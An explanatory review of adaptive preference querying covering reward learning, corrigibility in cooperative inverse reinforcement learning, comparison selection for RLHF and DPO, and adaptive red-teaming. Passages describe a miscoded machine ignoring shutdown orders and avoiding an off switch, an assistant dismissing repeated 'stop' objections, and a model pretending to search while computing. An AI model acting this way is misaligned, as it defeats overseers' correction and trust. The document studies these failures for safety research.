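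Merker and colleagues tested their method on twelve people and found that the new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward and made the other more effective. But they told participants to value an upright mug, close to the table and away from the laptop and the person. They also gave the program a correct list of the neglected features and tested random questions only in simulation. The study shows that people can communicate a given goal this way, but it could not reveal a value that the designers had failed to list.

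*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It models people with a set of AI personas and predicts their answers to further questions. On data from real users, choosing the most informative question each time worked best when the program could ask only a few. With more questions, a fixed, varied set that was the same for everyone could do better. According to the paper, the adaptive program can commit too early to the wrong personas, while a fixed set does not depend on misleading early answers. The wrong model also affected the fixed set, whose predictions could get worse as the number of questions grew.

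A few questions can still be useful. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested ways of tailoring a language model's answers to each user, and the improvements it found with simulated users also appeared in a study with 960 people. Half of the participants played an assigned persona, and the others chose according to their own preferences.

### Assistants that stop asking

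An assistant that acts on what it has learned must also decide when to stop asking. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the person if they want it and −2 if they don't, and the assistant estimates a probability p that they don't. Acting at once is worth 1 − 3p on average. Asking first is worth 1 − p if the person answers correctly, because the assistant then acts only if they want it to. The benefit of asking is therefore 2p. If answering a question takes time and attention worth 0.05 to the person, the assistant should stop asking once p falls below 2.5%. But the assistant calculates p from its response model, and if that model is wrong, p can become tiny even though the real probability that the action is unwanted hasn't fallen.

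The person may still object. Suppose p is 0.1% and the assistant assumes that people give the wrong instruction 10% of the time. The first "stop" raises p to 0.9%, and the second to 7.5%. Acting still looks worthwhile each time, so the assistant treats the objections as probable mistakes. The third raises p to 42%, and the assistant stops.

If every candidate reward in the model favours the action, no number of objections will help. The assistant then assigns a 10% probability to a mistaken "stop" under every candidate, so the objection leaves the posterior unchanged, as the passenger's unexpected choice did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes the general point that tracking uncertainty is not enough, because methods that do so estimate which candidate is right but not whether any is.

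Even a complete list of goals may not be enough if the assistant misreads the person's behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building with blocks. The robot knows that the goal is one of two shapes. At a crucial point, the person's shape requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person builds as if working alone, so it considers a block at the side twice as likely under the person's real goal. If it gave that goal a probability of b beforehand, the probability rises to

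$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Suppose a person places one block and a robot finishes the shape. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will finish the wrong shape whichever block the person places, because it will still give the right shape a probability below one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects people to choose moves partly to signal their goal. In this task, such a robot can identify the goal from one move. Other researchers have objected that it depends more heavily on its assumptions about the person, especially about whether the person means to teach.

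The theoretical case for assistants that accept correction comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows, and the machine infers it from the person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a machine that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to let a rational person switch it off, because that decision reveals what the person wants.

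*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove that reason. In one game, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal odds and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then takes that action whatever the person orders, because the calculated value is at least 2 either way. The −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time and lowers the expected value by 2.5, while all the other cases together can add at most 1.9.

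An off switch that the machine may ignore does not help, because the faulty formula never makes switching off look better. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can achieve an average of 0.9, but the faulty machine will take a route that avoids the switch if it can. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, and that the machine must also have no incentive to avoid it. These games show what can happen once a machine acts on a wrong model, but they do not measure any harm from adaptive selection, because the machine in them does not choose questions.

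Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot with missing features obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that simply follows orders. Extra features made the robot more obedient. They proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. This worked in their simulations, but Carey gives a counterexample. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial and then always carry out the bad one.

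*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts Carey's criticism but replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. It argues that total deference is undesirable, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. The post also relaxes some of the theory's other assumptions. If the game lasts several rounds, or the person sometimes gives the wrong instruction, the machine no longer always switches off when told to, but it typically pauses or asks about something else and is unlikely to go ahead with the rejected action. If answering is a burden for the person, the machine sometimes acts without asking first, but it still switches off when told to.

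The post favours assistants that ask only when they are uncertain, provided they are well calibrated, meaning that their actual error rate is close to the rate they predict. Its example of the danger is an assistant that is certain its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When the owner asks for chocolate, the assistant may conclude that the owner is biased against admitting a plain taste. An assistant with the wrong response model can be poorly calibrated without its posterior showing it. If it stops asking, it also loses the answers that might have exposed the error.

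## Does choosing comparisons adaptively improve the training of language models?

Developers train language models on judgments of which of two options is better, the same kind of answer that a robot uses to learn someone's preferences. They often need tens of thousands of these comparisons, so a method that needed fewer would save a lot of money. In recent tests, however, the usual methods of choosing comparisons by uncertainty have often done no better than choosing at random. The clearest gains came from looking for pairs that differ greatly in quality.

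### From comparisons to a trained model

A developer gives the language model a prompt, collects two responses and asks a judge, either a person or another AI model, which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a network, called a reward model, to score responses so that the scores predict the judge's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

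Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It treats a response y to a prompt x as having the reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where π_θ is the probability that the language model gives this response, π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant. For each comparison, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic curve, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. This makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

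An adaptive method can select which prompts to use and which two of several responses to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds the choice of which annotator to ask.

Doubts about the value of adaptive selection go back to the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. They trained three reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They assumed that people answer 10% of questions at random, but in this test a program answered, and it always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Disagreement between reward models can therefore be a poor guide to which questions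 to ask, even when the respondent makes no mistakes.

### Random pairs as a baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, which were trained to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. The adaptive method first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in DPO reward. The random baseline received the same number of labels. AI judges of varying quality supplied the labels and measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's.

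Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of setting, model and judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but with judges from the GPT-5 family, random pairs came out ahead in all six comparisons. The table shows five of the 27 combinations, with the change in accuracy on seven general benchmarks in percentage points:

| Setting, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, adaptive | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, adaptive |
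|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 62% | 64% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Each round of adaptive selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Adaptive selection usually saved no labels here. A developer who pays people for labels might accept a twentyfold increase in computing time if it saved enough of them.

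Adaptive selection most clearly helped Gemma-2B, the most fragile model, in the harmlessness setting. In one run with Beaver, a judge trained for safety, the model's responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, even though the win rate was above 70%. Adaptive selection avoided such collapses in this setting, whereas random selection lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, a weaker judge.

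Each combination had only three runs, and the spread of the Beaver results suggests that just one of the random runs collapsed. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, all three adaptive runs would avoid collapse by chance about 30% of the time. The same pattern appeared with a second judge, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But adaptive selection did not offer the same protection in the instruction-following setting, where it lost more than 9 points on average in three of the nine combinations.

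Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models need little steering and that their own responses already provide useful comparisons, so a random pair is good enough. The adaptive rule also has no differences to choose by at the start of training, because the language model is identical to its frozen copy and every response has a DPO reward of zero. Later, the differences reflect what training has changed so far, which may not match the quality of the responses. Oh and colleagues tested only one adaptive method and leave open whether the result holds for much larger models.

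### Pairs that differ in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more selection rules and found large gains for two of them. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families write responses. A set of small reward models estimates each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picks two responses, an AI judge scores them for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the reward models learn from the result.

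Three of the adaptive rules come from earlier work on duelling bandits, the problem of learning from comparisons which option is best. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB look for good responses and therefore often compare two strong ones. The two new rules look for a large gap in quality instead:

- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws plausible scores for the responses from the current estimates, and pairs a response with the highest score with one that has the lowest.
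- DeltaUCB pairs the two responses with the largest gap on an optimistic estimate, which is the upper limit for one response minus the lower limit for the other.

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column averages four benchmarks, and the third comes from a test of reward models.

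| Rule | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| *Not adaptive* | | |
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging each | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| *Adaptive, earlier rules* | | |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| *Adaptive, new rules* | | |
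| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the new rules produced better language models than training on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the full dataset without adaptive selection.

Much of the language models' gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random pairs, so the new rules still produce about twice the gain of random pairs.

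It is less clear how much of this gain comes from adapting. A fixed rule that needs no judging produced the best language model with DPO. The rule always pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. For DPO, the gap in quality between the two responses therefore seems to matter more than whether the program learns from earlier answers. But the fixed rule produced the worst reward model and did poorly with two other training algorithms, while DRTS and DeltaUCB did well throughout.

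Close pairs can be informative and still be poor training material. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers the better response with probability p, the answer provides Fisher information p(1 − p) about the reward gap. At the start of DPO training, the average push towards the better response is proportional to p − ½, because wrong answers push the other way.

| Reward gap | Chance that the judge prefers the better response | Information about the gap | Average push towards the better response |
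|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The closest pair provides more than five times as much information as the pair with a gap of 3, but only a ninth of the push. This fits the results for InfoMax, which produced one of the worst language models even though its reward model was at least as good as the one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues also conclude that reducing uncertainty is the wrong objective for collecting this kind of training data. The problem would remain even if the response model described the judge perfectly.

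Other goals favour comparing responses with similar rewards. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) aims for a reward model that predicts the preferred response in every pair. Its simpler method picks the pair for which the uncertainty about the reward gap most exceeds the estimated gap, so it stops querying pairs with a clear winner. In one constructed case with d independent pairs, one of which has a small gap ε, this reduces the number of labels needed from roughly d/ε² to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that means 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantees assume that the model of human choices is correct.

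The choice of prompts matters too. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses to each prompt, used a reward model to predict which response in each pair a judge would prefer, and measured how much these predictions varied. "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because its responses are similar, while "How to hack a computer?" has a higher one because its responses can range from a refusal to full instructions. They proved that the DPO training signal from a prompt cannot exceed a constant times the cube root of its variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth halves this limit.

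Guo and colleagues got a better model by training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance than by training on the whole UltraFeedback dataset. They describe the dataset's labels as human, but an AI model produced them. They chose all the prompts before training, so their result supports careful selection but not adaptive selection in particular. The theorem gives only an upper limit on how much a prompt can change the model, so a high-variance prompt may still change it little, or make it worse if the labels are bad.

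### AI judges in place of people

AI judges answered the questions in both 2026 comparisons, so the results show whether adaptive selection helped with those judges, but not how well it works when the model of a person is wrong. Measuring the effect of a wrong model would require running the same selection rule on respondents who follow the response model and on others who don't, as Sloman and colleagues did with simulated gamblers.

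The largest reported reduction in the number of comparisons also comes from a study with a simulated judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons from the original language model before training. The new method updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, adjusted the training signal to prevent collapse, and used its uncertainty to choose pairs. The tenfold reduction is the combined effect of all these changes. Asghari and colleagues also project, by extrapolation, a thousandfold reduction with a million comparisons.

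Collecting comparisons throughout training can help whether or not a program selects them. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. Oh and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training for both adaptive and random selection, so their random baseline had this advantage too.

The simulated judge in Asghari and colleagues' study was a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, and it chose between responses exactly according to the Bradley–Terry model. The program assumed the same rule, so its estimates of the judge's scores could be wrong, but its model of how those scores led to choices was correct.

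*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when the model of people is wrong. It shows that selecting prompts can stop a judge's biases from cancelling out. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt. On the first, an AI judge picks the longer response 10 percentage points more often than people do, and on the second 10 points less often. With random prompts, the judge's average preference for length matches people's. If a program takes 80% of its prompts from the first kind, the judge appears to favour length by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points more than people do. A reward model that treats the judge's answers as human will learn this error.

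Du and colleagues tested several selection rules on about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of responses. They learned a reward from the answers of 17 AI judges and a small number of human votes. They measured error as regret, which is how far the behaviour implied by the learned reward differs from the behaviour implied by a reward fitted to separate human votes.

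| How the program chose comparisons | Regret, in thousandths | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new comparisons | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Asking about the most uncertain outcomes was worse than asking no new questions. The D-optimal rule, which reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward's weights, had half the regret of random selection. The best rule, designed by Du and colleagues, counts only the information that a bias in the judge could not explain. For example, if the more helpful response in every pair were also longer by the same amount, the judge's answers could not distinguish a preference for helpfulness from a bias towards length, so the rule would select other pairs.

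These are large differences in regret, but the accuracy of predicted human choices varied by only about one percentage point. All the rules also used the same judges' answers, so the comparison cannot separate harm caused by judge bias from harm caused by other weaknesses of the uncertainty rule, such as selecting many similar questions. The adjusted rule depends on a model of the judge's bias, and in a simulation it did worse than a simpler rule when Du and colleagues had little earlier data to learn that bias from.

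### Human annotators who disagree

Few studies have tested adaptive selection with human annotators, and their results are mixed. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that adaptive strategies beat random selection when feedback was limited. But when *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced human labels for control tasks, no adaptive method outperformed the same method with random selection. In the main experiments, where a program answered without error, the study's own adaptive method had matched or beaten the alternatives on most tasks. No method predicted the human labels well, so the failure may be due more to the reward models than to the selection.

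One likely difficulty is that people's errors are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 3.6% in one human preference dataset and 39% in another, and notes that ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. A model that assumes a fixed rate of random answers, such as Christiano and colleagues' 10%, cannot capture this variation. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) points out that the uncertain cases an adaptive program tends to select often have the noisiest labels. Such a program can therefore make a large share of its queries where its assumption about noise is most wrong.

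Disagreement between people can also be mistaken for uncertainty. As in the example of the robot and the two baskets, a single reward model fitted to people with opposite preferences will predict an even chance for each option. A rule that selects comparisons with unpredictable outcomes will keep choosing such pairs, even though each annotator has a clear preference. *MiCRo* (2025) cites evidence that a single reward function systematically underfits a population with mixed preferences, and uses several reward functions instead. *LEMUR* (2026) used simulated teachers with conflicting preferences and learned a separate objective for each. It found that choosing the most uncertain comparisons was only modestly better than choosing at random.

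Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from the observation that an AI simulator predicts some people's preferences better than others'. Their method uses the simulator's labels for most comparisons and spends a limited budget of human labels where the simulator is probably wrong. It estimates the simulator's error from the predictions of three other AI models. If the simulator gives a response a 95% chance of being preferred and the other models average 40%, the expected squared error is

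$$0.4\times(1-0.95)^2+0.6\times0.95^2=0.54$$

If the simulator and the other models all predict 50%, the expected error is only 0.25. This method therefore chooses the first comparison, whereas a rule based on the simulator's own uncertainty would choose the second. The method can also give more weight to people the simulator represents badly. With one setting from the study, a given improvement counts about 2.7 times as much for a person whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.6 as for one whose labels score 0.8.

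When this method chose 20% of the comparisons for human labels, the trained language models recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. They also predicted preferences better than models trained with random or uncertainty-based selection. However, the "human" labels in this experiment came from synthetic personas. The method also relies on the other models to reveal the simulator's errors. If all the models are wrong about a person in the same way, the estimated error will be low and the program will be unlikely to ask that person anything.

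## What can adaptive red-teaming show about how often an AI system fails?

Red-teaming means probing an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour, so the respondent here is the system under test. In the adaptive version, a program chooses each new probe using its running estimate of where the system fails. Another AI model often plays the user. This can find failures quickly, but the share of probes that end in failure depends on which probes the program chose, so it doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

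Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish between using red-teaming as an "existence proof" that a system can fail and using it to estimate how often the system fails. One confirmed failure is enough for an existence proof. A failure rate is meaningful only once the tester has defined which requests it covers and what counts as a failure.

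### Finding failures and estimating their rate

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people use an AI system for three categories of task, and an adaptive search has settled on the category where it finds the most failures:

| Category | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures as a share of all use | Share of the search's probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 0.20% | 90% |
| B | 94% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 10% |
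| C | 5% | 4% | 0.20% | 0% |

The true failure rate is the sum of the fourth column, 0.49%. The failure rate in the search is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 18%, more than 36 times the true rate. But the search finds failures efficiently, with one in every five or six probes, compared with about one in 200 in a random sample of real use. It also identifies a category that accounts for 40% of all failures but only 1% of use.

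The tester can correct for the uneven probing by weighting each category's failure rate by its share of use, but has no measured failure rate for C. If the tester treats C as safe, the corrected figure is 0.01 × 20% + 0.94 × 0.1% = 0.29%, about 40% too low. Importance-weighted estimators, which apply such corrections probe by probe, can't estimate C's failure rate either.

A search can drop a category like C by chance. Ten early probes there would find no failures 66% of the time, and a program that is finding failures in A is unlikely to return to C. The estimate for B is also less reliable than it looks. If the search runs 1,000 probes, only 100 go to B, and there is a 90% chance that none of them finds a failure. The corrected rate would then be 0.2%.

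The measured failure rate also depends on how many attempts count as one test. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method got a single attempt per request and the other got the best of 392. A request that produces a failure 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts, so the second method would look far more effective even if each of its attempts were no better.

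Errors by the judge, the person or AI model that decides whether a response is a failure, matter most when failures are rare. If the true rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Take a random sample of use from the example, with α at 0.49%, and a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. The measured rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true one, and most of the flagged responses are fine. Someone looking for failures can discard those after reading them. Someone quoting the rate may never look.

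### CART

A system from Microsoft Research shows both sides of this. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use one AI model to write probes, a second as the target and a third as the judge. The program first sends one probe in each of 12 risk categories. For much of the rest of the run, it chooses categories by drawing a random number for each one from

$$\theta_r\sim\text{Beta}(f_r+1,\;n_r-f_r+1)$$

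where n is the number of probes so far in category r and f the number that found a failure. It then probes the category with the highest draw. Categories with many failures tend to win, but a category with few probes can still draw a high number.

This formula, the search's response model, assumes that each category has one fixed failure rate. But the rate also depends on the probes, which change during the run because the model that writes them sees earlier results. A category may therefore look dangerous partly because its probes have improved.

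The baseline, replay, sent stored prompts to the target unchanged. Such prompts can leak, as benchmark questions can. Across seven language models and three collections of test cases, CART found a higher failure rate than replay wherever a baseline was available. The gap was widest for agents that use tools, where replay found almost no failures. The failure rate counts unnecessary refusals and overconfident claims as well as harmful responses.

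Zhang and colleagues state that these rates describe what the search discovered and do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. One run of 99 probes shows why. The first 12 probes, one per category, found nothing. The thirteenth produced the first sign of a weakness, and the program sent 58 of the 87 probes after the first round (67%) to two categories. The single first-round probe in each of the other categories was weak evidence of safety, because a system that fails 20% of the time in a category passes one probe there 80% of the time.

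The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the target never changed. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of seven models as probe-writer and seven as judge:

| Method | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, 49 combinations | 8.1% | 77.0% |
| Replay of stored prompts, 7 judges | 0% | 5.5% |

The same system's measured failure rate ranges from 8% to 77%, depending on the probe-writer and judge. The choice of probe-writer accounts for 74% of the variation between combinations and the choice of judge for 6%. Each combination was run only once, so the remaining 20% could be due to particular pairings or to chance. The replay figures are also rough because this collection has only 76 cases, so 5.5% is about four failures.

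Running more probes does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write the probes and tracked the cumulative failure rate under each judge for up to 285 probes. No curve moved by more than 1.5 percentage points over the last 60, which they take as a sign that the estimates are stable. But the curves levelled off at values from 27.7% to 77.0%, and each value depended on the questions, as the slope fitted to the parabola did. Cumulative averages also flatten because each new probe changes them less. If 60% of the first 225 probes had found failures and only 50% of the last 60, the cumulative rate would still be 58%.

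The individual findings look more reliable than the rates. When six other AI models reviewed all 282 of the judge's verdicts from one run, they agreed with the pass or fail decision 98.9% of the time. These models may make the same mistakes as the judge, so human review of a sample would be stronger evidence.

The comparison with replay does not show how much of the gain comes from adapting, because CART also rewrites the stored prompts and places them in new contexts. A program could do both while choosing categories at random. Zhang and colleagues call for a comparison with randomly expanded test sets. They also report no confidence intervals. Ranking systems by their CART rates is risky too, because the search gives each target a different test.

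### What a clean result proves

Suppose an adaptive campaign finds nothing. How much this should reassure anyone depends on what the same campaign would have found in an unsafe system and in a safe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes q₁ for the chance that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system and q₀ for the chance that it finds one in an acceptably safe system. The evidence from one campaign that finds nothing is

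$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|\ \text{bits}$$

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, a clean result is nine times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. That is 3.17 bits, enough to take someone who started with even odds down to a 10% probability that the system is unsafe. If the campaign finds failures in 90% of safe systems too, a clean result is equally unlikely from either and yields nothing. Kaur gives these and similar figures as illustrations, not as measurements of real methods:

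| Procedure, with no failure found | Chance of a failure, unsafe system | Chance of a failure, safe system | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| One campaign | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Five independent campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 bits |

A fixed prompt set like the one in the last row would need about 4,400 prompts to match the single campaign in the first row. Well-designed adaptive testing can therefore provide evidence about safety very efficiently, even though its failure rate does not estimate anything in deployment.

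The same reasoning applies when a campaign succeeds. If a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against a safe one, a success multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the chance against a safe system is 85%, a success multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. The developer then still has a failure to fix, but has learned almost nothing about whether the system is unsafe. To interpret a success, the developer needs to know the success rate against safe systems as well as unsafe ones.

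Counting trials correctly is just as important. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each in response to the last answer, has run one trial, because the probes depend on one another. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. Kaur thinks miscounting these trials is the most likely way for testers to overstate their evidence. Results from fixed prompts can also be correlated. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 variants and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides 520 by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, leaving the equivalent of 153 independent prompts.

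The hard part is measuring q₁ and q₀. To measure q₁, a tester needs a reference system known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system already shown to be acceptably safe.

Finding no failures on a fixed set of prompts puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit can be high. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.57%. The system in the three-category example fails 0.49% of the time, which is below that limit.

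The limit also applies only to prompts like those tested. If a system fails only in situations that the test leaves out, it will pass every test no matter how often it fails in use. Extending the result to deployment therefore requires assuming a link between test and deployment, and Kaur's measurements suggest that this is a strong assumption. Prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled about 9,000 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still be close to what real attackers send.

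### Rates from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to estimate failure rates directly from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

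The study also had a baseline of prompts selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. Like an adaptive search, this fixed set leans towards known failures. Both the simulation and the selected prompts were used to predict whether the rate of each kind of misbehaviour would go up or down between models. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the selected prompts in 7 of 13, about as often as a coin toss.

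The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that rates would not change, and it was no better overall. In the worst case, it predicted that a model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attributed most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real software environment.

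Sampling real use also misses rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Searching for such failures directly is more likely to find them, and when they are catastrophic, finding them may matter more than knowing their rate.

### Simulated users who are too easy to please

When an AI model plays the user, the search relies on a second model, of how the system's users will behave. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks that normally use a simulated one. They compared the results with those of 31 simulators, using the same service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulator, so testing with that simulator would give a failure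 rate of 22% instead of 36%.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to supply all the details at once, seldom complained and often changed their approach when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. An adaptive search that uses such a simulated customer will find few of the failures that vague or impatient customers cause. It will rate those situations as safe and probe elsewhere, just as the search in the example abandoned C.

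Simulators can also produce success rates that are too low. Four that were trained specifically to imitate people produced rates below the human figure, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following the role-play instructions. In a small trial, telling a simulator how real customers differ made some features of its behaviour more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell, and its success rates matched theirs less closely.

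Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that testing with simulated users both underestimated and overestimated an agent's success with people within one benchmark. They grouped 18 shopping tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, then gave the tasks to people in the United States. The agent succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

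Part of this gap may be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% will have no successes in five runs about a third of the time, so the "impossible" tasks will include some that are possible. The same error occurs when an adaptive search picks its targets from a few early results, because some of those results are also due to chance.

The gap between simulated and real success rates also differed between groups of speakers. It averaged 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 51% of tasks from the first group and 39% from the second. Changing the simulator moved the agent's success rate by up to nine points, so Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results from several simulators. Those simulators could still agree because they share an error, such as excessive politeness.

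Simulated users can also misjudge the outcome. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) describes a request for a video channel's name, logo and banner. The simulated user gave similar approval to an agent that delivered the image files and one that delivered only prompts for making them. A search that relied on this feedback would not record the second result as a failure.

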